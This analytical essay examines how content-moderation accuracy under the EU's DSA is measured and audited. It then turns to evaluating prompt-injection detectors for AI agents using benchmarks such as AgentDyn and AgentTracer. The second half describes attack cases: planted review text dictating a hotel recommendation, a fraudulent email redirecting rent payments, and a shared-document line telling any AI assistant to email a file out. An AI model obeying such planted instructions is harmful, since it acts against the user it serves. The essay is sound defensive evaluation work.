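Article 21 of the DSA lets users take a dispute with a platform to an independent body outside the courts. Appeals Centre Europe is one such body, and its *Transparency Report* covers cases from April 2025 to March 2026, mostly about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Users submit disputes for free. The Centre checks that a dispute is eligible, requests the content from the platform and judges, with reference to human rights, whether the platform's decision followed its own policies. The Centre's decisions don't bind the platforms.

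The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It decided 2,907 of them after reviewing the content and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 (59%). In another 7,378 cases, mostly about suspended accounts, the platform did not supply the content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. These default rulings are not evidence that the platform was wrong, and counting them as errors would give an error rate of 88%.

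The largest group of reviewed cases concerns posts that someone had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up:

| Platform | Decisions reviewed | Decisions overturned | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 291 | 242 | 83% |
| Instagram | 565 | 418 | 74% |
| Facebook | 385 | 235 | 61% |
| YouTube | 192 | 111 | 58% |
| All four | 1,433 | 1,006 | 70% |

Each overturned decision is a miss under the Centre's reading of the platform's rules. Misses are hard to find in a live system because nobody reviews most of what a platform leaves up, so a thousand documented cases are valuable. The Centre also overturned 35 of the 77 hate-speech removals it reviewed, so the platforms both left up prohibited posts and removed permitted ones, as the commercial classifiers did in outside tests.

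### Why 70% is not an error rate

A case reaches the Centre only after someone has noticed a post, reported it, failed to get it removed and decided to continue. People are more likely to continue when they think the platform is clearly wrong. Suppose a platform rejects 100,000 reports and is wrong about 2,000 of them, an error rate of 2%. If users dispute 1,000 of the wrong decisions and 430 of the 98,000 right ones, a perfect reviewer would overturn about 70% of the disputed decisions. A platform that is wrong half the time could have the same overturn rate.

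Three campaign groups that focus on hate speech, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the disputes the Centre reviewed over content that platforms had left up, and won 68% of them. They probably supplied most of the 1,433 hate-speech cases. The Slovak group, digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed disputes and the Polish group, the "Never Again" Association, won 64%. Each group chose its own cases, so this gap doesn't mean that platforms moderate Polish better than Slovak. The choice of cases could also explain differences between platforms. TikTok may have the highest overturn rate because it makes more mistakes, or because people sent the Centre clearer violations from TikTok.

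Some cases also resemble one another. After a Champions League football match in March 2026, another organisation submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. The Centre overturned all 20 decisions it had reviewed by the end of the period. Because these 20 cases involved similar comments about one match, they are weak evidence about the rest of Instagram's moderation, though they are good evidence that it failed to remove that kind of abuse.

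Selection can also hide errors. If a platform doesn't send the Centre a disputed post within 30 days, the Centre can still judge it through the user's link if the post was left up, but not if it was removed. About two thirds of the Centre's nearly 1,800 decisions on removed content were defaults. The 52% overturn rate among the rest would be too low if platforms withheld cases they expected to lose, though the Centre's data don't show that they did. Poor appeal procedures may also keep users from disputing some decisions. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's procedures for reporting illegal content and challenging decisions don't comply with the DSA.

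The Centre's figures don't separate automated decisions from human ones either. An automated filter may have passed a post at upload, and a person or another classifier may then have rejected a user's report about it. The Centre judges only the final outcome. It says most of digiQ's cases contained Slovak hate speech that automated filters had missed or the platform had never assessed. A better classifier might fix the first problem but not the second, and each counts as an overturned decision.

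The Centre knows of only a handful of cases from the three campaign groups in which a platform carried out the Centre's decision. In the rest, the platform rejected the decision or did not respond. Some of these may be real disagreements about what a policy prohibits, like the disputed labels in hate-speech datasets, but there is no reason to assume this when a platform did not respond.

### What TikTok's accuracy figure counts

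Unlike an appeals body, a platform can examine decisions that nobody disputes. In its EU report for the second half of 2025, published in February 2026 and covered by Social Media Today, TikTok said it removed about 112 million pieces of content. It also said that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that 97.6% of these automated decisions were confirmed as correct.

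If 93.8% of the removals were automated, there were about 105 million automated removals. At an error rate of 2.4%, about 2.5 million of these would be wrong, or nearly 14,000 a day. Even with 97.6% of removals correct, many users would therefore have a post wrongly removed. The 97.6% figure also measures only precision, so it doesn't show how many violating posts TikTok's systems missed.

Even as a measure of precision, the 97.6% figure depends on how TikTok determined which removals were correct. If people re-examined a random sample of removals, the figure is a direct estimate. If TikTok counted every removal as correct unless a user successfully appealed, the true precision could be much lower. For example, if 100 of 1,000 removals were wrong and users successfully appealed 25 of them, TikTok would report 97.5% accuracy, although its precision would be 90%. TikTok's *DSA Transparency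 Report* (2023) treated appeal outcomes as the relevant measure of its automated moderation. It is unclear whether TikTok still did so in its 2025 figures.

TikTok's earlier results are hard to compare with its later ones. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a post about the first half of 2025, gives an accuracy rate of 99.2% and 27.8 million removals. If both accuracy rates measured the same thing, the error rate tripled within six months. However, Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that the later removal total includes comments for the first time. That could explain much of the rise in removals and perhaps some of the fall in accuracy.

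TikTok's worldwide figures suggest a higher error rate than its EU figure does. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* lists 175.3 million videos removed and 8.4 million reinstated after further review, or 4.8%. For the second quarter of 2026, allAfrica's *Kenya*, a news item that includes global totals, lists 188.3 million removals and about 6.3 million reinstatements, or 3.3%. These numbers cover only videos and include human decisions, and some reinstated videos may have been removed in an earlier quarter. TikTok's automated removals in the EU may well be more accurate than its removals worldwide. But reversals normally miss some errors, so it's surprising that the worldwide reversal rate is higher than the error rate implied by the EU figure.

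A later Social Media Today article reports about 104 million EU removals in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automated. The automated share is still rising slightly, so the unexplained accuracy measure matters more.

### What the DSA requires platforms to publish

Article 15(1)(e) of the DSA requires platforms that use automated moderation to publish indicators of its accuracy, its possible rate of error and the safeguards they apply. It sets no minimum accuracy. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break the indicators down by official EU language. These platforms report every six months and most other services once a year, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Formats varied widely until the Commission introduced a common, machine-readable template for data from July 2025 onwards. Platforms published the first reports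 using it in February 2026.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined these first reports from eight social media platforms. The template requires accuracy, precision and recall (the detection rate). The platforms reported these overall values for their automated moderation:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
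|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.8% | 98.65% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.27% | 99.96% |

YouTube's figures for user content show why accuracy alone is a poor measure when violations are rare. Accuracy is the share of all items that a system classifies correctly, including harmless items it leaves alone. YouTube's three values imply that about 1.1% of the items in its calculation were violating, so a system that never flagged anything would also be about 98.9% accurate. YouTube's recall is so low that the company may have counted something unusual, but a reader couldn't detect a problem from the accuracy figure alone.

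TikTok's recall of 93.8% is the same figure that the press reported as the automated share of its enforcement. TikTok may have calculated recall as the share of all the violating content it had found, by any means, that automation handled. The calculation would then leave out any violation that neither a classifier nor a person found.

The accuracy figure supports this explanation. Out of 1,000 violating items, a recall of 93.8% means the system caught 938 and missed 62, and a precision of 97.6% adds about 23 false alarms. Without counting any harmless posts that the system correctly left up, 938 of these 1,023 decisions were correct, or 91.7%, which is close to the 91.8% TikTok reported. Most posts on a platform are harmless, so including a normal share of them would have produced a much higher accuracy. TikTok's figures therefore seem to exclude nearly everything its systems left up. This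 is an inference from three rounded numbers, not a definition that TikTok has given.

The same arithmetic shows that Snapchat's figures for precision, recall and accuracy can't all describe the same set of decisions. With its precision and recall, 1,000 violating items would produce 950 correct detections, 50 misses and about 61 false alarms. Snapchat reported 84% accuracy, but accuracy would be about 90% on those decisions alone, and every harmless post correctly left up would raise it.

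These problems make the table an unreliable way to rank the platforms. Facebook's recall may be lower than TikTok's (52% against 93.8%) simply because Facebook searched harder for what it missed. A proper estimate of recall requires people to label a large random sample of the posts that the system left up. If one in 1,000 of those posts is violating, reviewers would need to read 10,000 to find about ten. A platform that skips this work will usually report a higher recall than one that does it.

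The breakdown by language is also incomplete. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Trujillo and colleagues describe LinkedIn's reporting in two conflicting ways. Country figures are a weak substitute because people in one country post in several languages and people in several countries share a language. A classifier could have high overall recall and still miss most hate speech in Slovak, the language of most of digiQ's disputes.

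### Counts of decisions and judgements about them

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute argues that the DSA mostly requires the wrong numbers. He distinguishes operational metrics, which count removals, complaints and appeals, from evaluation metrics such as precision and recall, which require a person to judge whether the decisions were right. He considers Article 15(1)(e) the only provision in the law that requires an evaluation metric, and calls the information published under it so far essentially meaningless.

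His example is Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content, which roughly doubled from the previous quarter to a peak of 66.6 million in late 2024. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy concludes that Meta wrongly acted against at least somewhat more content than before. He can't estimate how much more, because many affected users never appeal and some groups appeal more readily than others. An expert panel that Facebook commissioned had warned about this in 2019 and recommended publishing reversal rates, but not as the only public measure of accuracy.

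Davy's complaint that platforms don't publish precision and recall is out of date for most of the platforms in the table. His objection that the template rules prescribe a format but don't address how the metrics are defined is still valid. If TikTok can report its automated share as recall, platforms' numbers are not comparable just because they appear under the same column heading.

Trujillo and colleagues also checked the reports against a second public record. Whenever a platform restricts a post, it must give the user a statement of reasons and send a copy to the Commission's Transparency Database. The researchers collected all 630 million statements that the eight platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. They then compared the number of actions that each platform took on its own initiative under its terms of service, which should be about the same in both records:

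| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
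| X | none | 20.9 million |

For Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, the two counts differ by less than a tenth. TikTok's differ by almost 90 million, and YouTube's report contains more than 170 times as many actions as the database. An error rate can't give a reliable number of errors when the number of decisions is this uncertain.

The two records also conflict about automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their statements in the database as fully automated. X marked almost all its statements as involving no automation, although it had acted on nearly all the posts on the day they appeared. Trujillo and colleagues consider that speed implausible for human reviewers. X's report, however, was among the most complete of the eight, and the researchers suspect that separate teams prepare the two records.

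Even with better labels, the statements wouldn't let a researcher check whether a particular removal was correct. They contain only metadata, such as the date, the ground for the decision and the type of content, and don't let an outsider find the post itself. A researcher can still use them to check whether a platform's counts agree.

### What statutory auditors check

Article 37 of the DSA requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an independent audit every year. The platform chooses and pays the auditor. To limit conflicts of interest, the law prohibits fees that depend on the result and excludes firms that provided other services to the platform in the previous twelve months. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) analysed the first nineteen audit reports, published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY conducted nine of the audits.

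Auditors use two basic methods. In substantive testing, they examine a sample of results, for example by checking published numbers against internal records or reading individual moderation decisions to see whether staff followed the procedure. This can reveal errors that a well-designed process failed to prevent, but only in the sampled items. In control testing, they examine the process that is supposed to produce correct results, such as approval steps, monitoring and quality checks. The findings can support a conclusion about a whole year of decisions, provided the process works as documented. Zornetta found that the auditors relied mainly on substantive testing, perhaps because many platforms' compliance procedures were still immature.

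The auditor must reach "reasonable assurance", which means having enough evidence to state that the information is materially correct. The weaker standard, "limited assurance", only requires the auditor to state that they found no sign of a material error. Zornetta argues that reasonable assurance is almost impossible to determine because the rules neither define a material error nor set benchmarks. If a platform reported a precision of 97.6% and the true value were 96%, the gap would be only 1.6 percentage points, but the share of wrong removals would be two thirds higher than reported. Each auditor would have to decide whether that error was material.

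When the rules set no benchmark, auditors often adopt the platform's own. For example, the DSA requires platforms to submit statements of reasons "without undue delay" but does not define the phrase. YouTube set itself a target of four days, and its auditor rated it partly compliant because it missed that target for 14% of its statements. A platform with a looser target could have submitted its statements just as late and passed.

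### What the first audits found

Auditors rated twelve of the nineteen services compliant with the basic reporting duties in Article 15(1) and reached no conclusion on LinkedIn. Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat were partly compliant, and Booking.com, X and the fashion retailer Zalando were not compliant. Most of the failures at these six services concerned missing categories or unreliable counts, not the accuracy of classifiers.

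X's failure did concern accuracy, because its report omitted the error rates of its automated systems and the safeguards around them, both of which Article 15(1)(e) requires. It also left out the grounds for users' complaints. An auditor can find such omissions by comparing the report with the law, without testing any moderation decisions.

Finding Zalando's errors took more work. The auditor applied Zalando's counting method to the company's internal data and got different numbers from the published report. Substantive testing is most useful in cases like this, where an outsider with only the report could not have found the mismatch. But the check still relied on Zalando's data and method, so if the company had recorded a wrong removal as correct, the recount would have repeated the mistake.

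LinkedIn's auditor could not check even that far, because the company had no documented inventory of the processes and systems behind its report, and they were too complex for the auditor to design another test. Booking.com's auditor couldn't rely on the company's controls and found that its numbers of government orders were incorrect.

A platform can pass the audit and still moderate badly. TikTok was among the twelve compliant services, even though in its September 2023 report it had judged its automated moderation by the outcomes of appeals. Since Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, a platform could publish a very low recall, prove that it had calculated the number correctly, and still comply fully.

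The audits also missed inconsistencies between records. X's transparency report listed 19,828 automated actions for violations of its terms, but X did not report using automation in any of its statements to the Transparency Database. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, still found it fully compliant with the duty to submit statements. Zornetta suspects that the auditor checked whether X was sending statements, not whether they were complete or accurate. Few auditors systematically compared the two records, though this requires no access to a platform's internal systems.

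According to KPMG, which conducted three of the first audits, six platforms designated in 2024 had to be audited for the first time in the 2024/25 round. Two of them, the online marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had not published an audit report by December 2025.

The 2026 audit round is the first that could test the precision and recall figures in the new template. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the documents in December 2026, before platforms had published all of them. It reports that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after the site again refused to introduce age verification throughout. An auditor can establish that failure by checking whether the safeguard exists, but testing TikTok's 93.8% would require people to label a fresh sample of posts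 that its systems had left up.

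## When is it unclear whether content fits the task?

Labelling a fresh sample gives an error rate only if reviewers can agree on the labels. For detectors that compare content with a task, they often can. For example, PIGuard was plainly wrong to flag the confirmation "Password updated." In other cases, two careful reviewers with the same request and content may disagree, usually because the answer depends on something the user never wrote down. Training the detector better can reduce plain errors like PIGuard's, but resolving a disputed case requires somebody to supply the missing fact or set a rule.

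### When the user delegates

Suppose a user writes "do what my landlord's email asks", and the email contains requests to send a meter reading and to pay the rent into a new account. Both requests come from the source the user named. To judge the second one, a detector would need information that the user's message doesn't contain, namely whether the landlord really wrote the email and whether the user meant to let the landlord change payment details.

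*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests by how much they leave to outside content. A fully specified request gives the action and all its details, such as a request to change an address that includes the new address. "Pay the bill in bill-december-2023.txt" gives the action but leaves the payee and amount to the file. A request to do everything on a to-do list at some web address leaves even the action open. Attacks generally succeeded most often with this last type of request, both on undefended agents and on agents protected only by content filters.

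One way to handle delegation is to limit a document's authority. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that investigates incidents after the fact by tracing a suspicious tool call back through an agent's log to the text that caused it. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, AgentTracer allows the file to supply only the payee and amount. If the user asks the agent to configure a system according to a manual, the manual may supply the steps. If one of those steps is to read a spreadsheet, the agent may take data from the spreadsheet but not instructions.

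This rule stops authority from passing along a chain of documents, but it does not check whether the first document should have any. A fraudster who changes the payee in the bill stays within the rule, and "do what my landlord's email asks" would authorise payment to the new bank account.

Knowing who wrote a text would help, but test designers sometimes leave that unclear too. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) criticise an AgentDojo task in which the injection sits in the main text of a website belonging to a harmless character called Dora. Dora wouldn't attack her own visitors, and an outsider normally couldn't edit her page, so a detector has no good way to tell whose instruction it is. In their own version of the site, the injection can only appear in an advertising banner, where a stranger could plausibly buy space. The text's position is then evidence of who wrote it, but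 a detector can use it only if the developer passes on the page's structure as well as its words.

### When the request is vague

A user writes "sort out my subscriptions", and the agent finds an email from a streaming service offering a lower price if they switch to an annual plan today. The switch could be what the user wants or an unwelcome purchase. To tell which, a detector would need information that the request doesn't contain: the user's budget, their future plans and how much freedom they meant to give the agent.

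Some gaps in a request are easier to fill. A user who asks an agent to send a report rarely mentions that the agent must first find and open the file. To infer such steps, AgentTracer combines the request with a knowledge base that lists the preparation usually required for each of 11 types of operation, such as reading, deleting or sending. It then checks that every tool call is a permitted action, affects a permitted target and respects any conditions. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, the user wants a payroll file summarised and only the summary sent to an auditor, provided the total exceeds $1 million. AgentTracer adds finding and reading the file as permitted steps and records the recipient, the threshold and the "summary only" restriction as conditions.

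The payroll request omits steps but specifies the result. "Sort out my subscriptions" leaves out the result itself, which can't be inferred from general knowledge about operations.

When Yao and colleagues replaced this structured check with an LLM's direct judgement, the system located the injected text in 64% of 100 attacks, down from 91%. They attribute the drop to vague requests, which give an LLM too little to judge against. That is plausible, but they didn't separate the results by how vague the requests were, and the change removed both the knowledge base and the three-part check.

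A human assistant given a vague instruction would ask for clarification. Agents tested in AgentDyn often did the same. For example, when a task unexpectedly required a one-time code sent by email, they stopped and waited for confirmation. This lowered their scores, so Li and colleagues added an instruction to complete all tasks without asking the user. The change makes automatic testing possible, but it removes what may be the best response to an unclear case. In real use, a short question takes the user only a few seconds to answer.

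### When the task changes midway

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a phone charger. At checkout, the shop's page displays a notice to log in first, and the shop then emails a code that the agent has to fetch from the user's inbox. The user's request didn't mention the inbox. A detector would need to determine whether the extra step is necessary and whether the notice comes from the shop itself, but the request contains neither fact.

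The user can change the task too, for example by writing "actually, get the cheaper one and send it to my sister". The conversation then shows that the new address fits the task, but a detector that stores only the opening request will treat the address as suspicious. OpenAI's guardrail avoids this by passing recent turns of the conversation to the judge.

AgentDyn tests changes that come from the environment. Li and colleagues combined its 60 user tasks, which cover shopping, software development on GitHub, and daily life, with 28 attacker goals to make 560 attack cases. Every task requires the agent to revise its plan and includes at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent must read to finish. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require replanning. A defence can therefore do well on AgentDojo by holding the agent to a plan made from the user's request alone,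 or by ignoring every instruction in outside content.

Li and colleagues tested ten defences. The table shows results for seven of them with GPT-4o as the agent's model.

| Defence | How it decides | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | classifies the text alone | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
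| PIGuard | classifies the text alone | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | classifies the text alone | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Tool Filter | selects permitted tools from the request at the start | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | turns the request into a fixed program | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | updates the permitted tools as the task proceeds | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | plans from the request, then checks departures from the plan | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

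CaMeL's perfect security is worth little here because the agent never completed a task. The results for Tool Filter and CaMeL are what one would expect if the request doesn't contain enough information to plan from. Tool Filter, for example, removed tools that looked irrelevant at first but turned out to be essential later.

DRIFT is the closest of these to a task-comparing detector because it includes an LLM that judges whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. It kept the attack success rate below 1% but cut completed tasks from 32 of 60 to 18. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed tasks fell from 31 to 22. Li and colleagues attribute the drops to DRIFT's dependence on its initial plan, but they didn't test the LLM check by itself. They also didn't test Task Shield or AlignSentinel, so AgentDyn's published results don't show how well those two handle helpful instructions.

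Li and colleagues attribute the near-total failure of ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard to confusion between helpful and malicious instructions. Earlier results suggest a simpler explanation, that both detectors often flag clean outputs. In Liu's tests, each flagged about 30% of AgentDojo's clean outputs. AgentDyn's tasks average 7.1 steps, so if each step produced one output and errors were independent, a 30% false-positive rate would disrupt about 92% of tasks even without any helpful instructions. A tester would have to run the same tasks without the helpful instructions to separate the two causes.

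Li and colleagues chose older agent models for the table because newer ones have probably seen the standard attack template in training. They report that the defences still performed poorly with newer models such as GPT-5.1. Other developers have begun to use the benchmark. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, uses it to check whether a guard model lets harmless tasks finish.

### When planted text stays within the task

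A user asks which of two hotels has better reviews, and a line planted in one review instructs the agent to recommend Hotel A. The agent reads the same pages and makes the same tool calls as it would without that line, and only its answer changes. A detector would have to determine whether the line is evidence about the hotels or an attempt to dictate the answer, but the user's request doesn't specify which sources to trust.

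Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, argue that methods that look for a change of task may fail here. They trained a simple classifier on the internal state of an LLM that had read the suspect text without the user's request. PIShield checks whether the text contains an instruction, so its topic shouldn't matter.

The tests of PIShield include two collections of long documents, Musique and NarrativeQA, with an inserted instruction to give a particular wrong answer to the user's own question. The tests compare PIShield with two detectors that look for a change of task. AttentionTracker measures whether the model's attention moves away from the original instruction, and TaskTracker measures how far the model's internal state shifts after it reads outside data.

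| Detector | Musique, clean texts flagged | Musique, attacked texts flagged | NarrativeQA, clean texts flagged | NarrativeQA, attacked texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionTracker | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| TaskTracker | 86% | 78% | 71% | 66% |
| PIShield | 2% | 100% | 0% | 98% |

The two rival detectors fail on these collections because they flagged most of the clean texts as well as the attacked ones. TaskTracker flagged clean texts slightly more often than attacked ones. If the detectors had missed planted instructions because they were close to the task, as argued, they would have passed the attacked texts. Document length is a likely cause, since both detectors wrongly flagged at most 5% of clean items on four collections of short texts. A fairer test would keep the documents the same and vary only how closely the planted instruction resembles the task.

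Developers of task-comparing detectors can also reply that a change of topic is only one kind of mismatch. The user wanted an answer based on the reviews, so an instruction to name Hotel A conflicts with the request even though it concerns hotels. A detector can check whether a text informs the agent's answer or is meant to control it. AlignSentinel's separation of aligned from misaligned instructions would allow this check. But the Qwen judge missed answer-altering attacks in BIPIA, which suggests that developers have to build the check in.

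PIShield's clean training data contained no inserted instructions, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate instructions in the data it checks may trigger false alarms. They call the line between harmless and malicious instructions "often ambiguous". A detector of this kind could well flag the shop's notice to log in, and testing it on AgentDyn would show how often it flags such instructions.

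Neither approach helps if the attacker posts a false review that contains no instruction. The review fits the request, so the agent could catch the attack only by checking whether the review is true.

### How adjudication changes an error rate

Yao and colleagues also measured how often AgentTracer's check flags legitimate behaviour. In 100 AgentDyn logs without any injection, it flagged 38 of the 394 steps it could evaluate. Manual review reclassified 25 of the 38 as real deviations, where the agent had strayed from the request without an attacker's help. Excluding those steps left 13 false alarms among 369 legitimate steps.

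The table shows how the false-positive rate depends on that review. The middle row is hypothetical.

| Treatment of the 25 steps | False alarms | Harmless steps | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are real deviations (as published) | 13 | 369 | 3.5% |
| 15 are real deviations and 10 are not | 23 | 379 | 6.1% |
| All count as false alarms | 38 | 394 | 9.6% |

If errors were independent, a log with four checked steps, about the average here, would have a 13% chance of at least one false alarm at the lowest rate and a 33% chance at the highest. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two rates. The 95% interval around the published 3.5% runs from about 2% to 6%. It should be somewhat wider, because AgentDyn has only 60 tasks and some of the 100 logs must therefore repeat a task.

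The right rate to use depends on what the flags are for. All 38 were wrong as evidence of an injection, because no log contained one, but 25 correctly identified steps where the agent had departed from the request. AgentTracer attributes an incident to an injection only if it can trace a path of deviating steps from outside text to the incident, so a single mistaken flag does little harm there. A detector that stops the agent at every flagged step would do more harm, although its user might welcome the 25 interruptions that caught a mistake.

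The 25 deviations all come from steps that AgentTracer had flagged, and Yao and colleagues report no matching review of the 356 steps it passed. Any deviations among those steps would affect the detection rate more than the false-positive rate. If a review had found ten, the false-positive rate would rise only from 3.5% to 3.6%, but the detector would have missed 10 of 35 deviations.

Yao and colleagues don't state who did the review or whether the reviewers knew AgentTracer's verdicts. Both matter, because a detector's developers benefit from each alarm they reclassify as correct, and a reviewer who knows that a step was flagged may look harder for something wrong with it. The user who wrote the request knows best what they meant, but may not recognise a fraudulent email. A simulated test has no real user, so the person who wrote the task is the nearest substitute.

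A sounder procedure would mix flagged and unflagged steps, hide the verdicts, and have at least two people from outside the development team judge each step independently. Putting the steps they disagree on in a separate category would show readers how much of the error rate is in dispute.

### What a detector's verdict can reveal about the labels

After reviewers have recorded their own judgements, the detector's verdicts may still help them find wrong labels, because when a detector confidently disagrees with a label, the label is sometimes wrong. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text by giving probabilities, on 44 benchmarks covering ten kinds of failure by AI models, including prompt injection. Jev's confident disagreements led them to faulty labels in three benchmarks. In four more, the labels depended on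 facts that Jev never received.

One of the faulty benchmarks was Open-Prompt-Injection, on which Jev's AUROC was 0.231, far worse than guessing. Its labels were supposed to record whether a model had followed an injected instruction, but they recorded whether the model had done the injected task correctly. A model that obeyed the attacker and got the answer wrong therefore counted as having resisted. The original labels marked 211 of 300 responses as failures, and the number rose to 293 when Guo and colleagues counted every response that followed the injection. The fault is in how models' responses were labeled, so it shouldn't affect AlignSentinel's results on the same benchmark, which concern inputs.

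Jev also scored badly on a test from Tensor Trust, but the labels weren't to blame. In this test, an attacker tries to make a model grant access that it is supposed to protect, and 137 of the 300 attempts succeeded. Jev's AUROC was 0.953, but its F1 score at the default threshold of 0.5 was only 0.095. The formula for F1 is:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

F1 is high only if precision and detection rate are both high. If Jev had flagged seven successful attacks and three failed ones, for example, its precision would be 70%, its detection rate 5% and its F1 0.095. Flagging everything would have given an F1 of 0.627. Guo and colleagues found that Jev gave probabilities that were too low on tests like this one, which meant that few attacks reached a probability of 0.5. With a threshold fitted to part of the data and tested on the rest, F1 rose to 0.928. The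 detector needed a different threshold, but anyone who saw only the first F1 score might have concluded that the cases were hard to judge.

Guo and colleagues also tried giving Jev more context. In four benchmarks, they could add a relevant fact that Jev lacked but a deployed monitor might have, such as the goal a developer had set for the model. Jev clearly improved on only one of the four. Facts that define the label helped more. On a privacy benchmark, giving Jev the list of items that counted as secret raised its AUROC from 0.79 to 0.95. The equivalent for an agent's detector would be a list of what the user did and didn't want, which users seldom write.

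People also disagree about simpler questions than whether an action serves a request. On HarmBench, annotators judged whether a model had complied with a harmful request and agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.736. Jev agreed with individual annotators about equally well. On StrongREJECT, a similar collection, Jev and the benchmark's usual LLM judge differed on 116 responses, and Jev matched the human labels on 49% of them. In both collections, the harmfulness of a reply is mostly visible in the text. Judging whether the user had an annual subscription in mind also requires a guess about the user, so agreement could easily be lower.

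## Which audit methods and detector designs carry over to agents and regulated use?

Auditors can reuse most content moderation audit methods on a detector that compares content with a task, as long as every test item pairs the content with a user's request. Appeals carry over least well, because users often never see the text that misled their agent. The most practical detector designs check only actions that could do real harm and let the agent try another approach after an alarm. The European Union's AI Act will require testing, oversight and records for some agents from December 2027, but it sets no minimum detection rate.

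### What each method becomes for an agent

The agent versions in this table are inferences from moderation, not established practice.

| Method in moderation | Version for an agent | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting pairs of sentences | One tool output or action judged under two requests | How often such cases occur in use |
| Error rates by group | Error rates by tool, format, language and type of request | What causes a difference |
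| Swapping one word | Changing a detail that shouldn't matter | Which verdict is right |
| Reviewing posts left up | Reviewing what the detector passed | Rare misses |
| Appeals | Users' responses to warnings | Injections that nobody noticed |

HateCheck includes contrasting pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning. An auditor can adapt this method to agents by keeping the content fixed and changing the request. Suppose Priya emails asking to move Thursday's meeting to Friday, and the agent proposes that calendar change. The change fits the request "do what Priya asks in her last email" but not "summarise my unread mail". A detector that ignores the request gets the same input in both cases and returns the same verdict, so one of its two verdicts is wrong. It would score 50% on single items but 0% on pairs where both verdicts must be correct, while random guessing would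 get a quarter of the pairs right. Scoring by pair would help show whether a detector such as AlignSentinel uses the request or mostly recognises wording.

These pairs work best for testing detectors that check an agent's proposed actions. Priya's email doesn't become an attack because the user wanted only a summary, so a detector that screens incoming text should normally pass it under both requests. To test that kind of detector, an auditor needs text that addresses the agent directly, such as a line in a shared document telling any AI assistant to email the file to the whole team.

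Breakdowns matter because an overall rate can hide a high error rate in a small group. If Finnish calendar invitations make up 1% of an agent's tool outputs and the detector wrongly flags 10% of them, they add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall FPR. Small groups also need large enough samples of their own, because even 150 Finnish invitations without a false alarm only show that the rate is below about 2%.

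For agents, the equivalent of a word-swap test is to change the format, language or name. Liu in effect ran such a test when he removed the field names from tool outputs, and PIGuard's false positive rate fell by two thirds. Some changes, such as replacing a colleague's address with a stranger's, wouldn't be fair tests because they change who is asking, and a good detector might well respond to that.

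### Why misses are so hard to count

Injections are probably too rare for a random sample of passed outputs to reveal many misses. Suppose a service screens a million tool outputs, of which 1,000 contain an injection, and the detector catches 900. Reviewers who read 3,000 random passed outputs would find an average of 0.3 of the 100 misses. They would probably find none, and could then conclude only that the detector missed fewer than about 1,000 injections, so they couldn't rule out a detection rate below 50%.

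Reviewers can look where misses are likelier, for example among outputs that scored just below the threshold or that a second detector flagged. They then scale the results back up. With N outputs in each group h, of which they review n and find m misses, the estimated total is:

misses = Σ N(h) × m(h) / n(h), over all groups h

If 20,000 of the passed outputs look suspicious, and reviewers check 1,000 of them and find four misses, the estimate for that group is 80 misses. If they check 2,000 of the remaining 969,000 and find none, the estimate is zero, but the upper limit is about 1,450. The targeted search gives developers real misses to learn from, but many more could remain among the other outputs. To get a usable detection rate, the auditor has to plant attacks, and the rate applies only to the kinds of attack planted.

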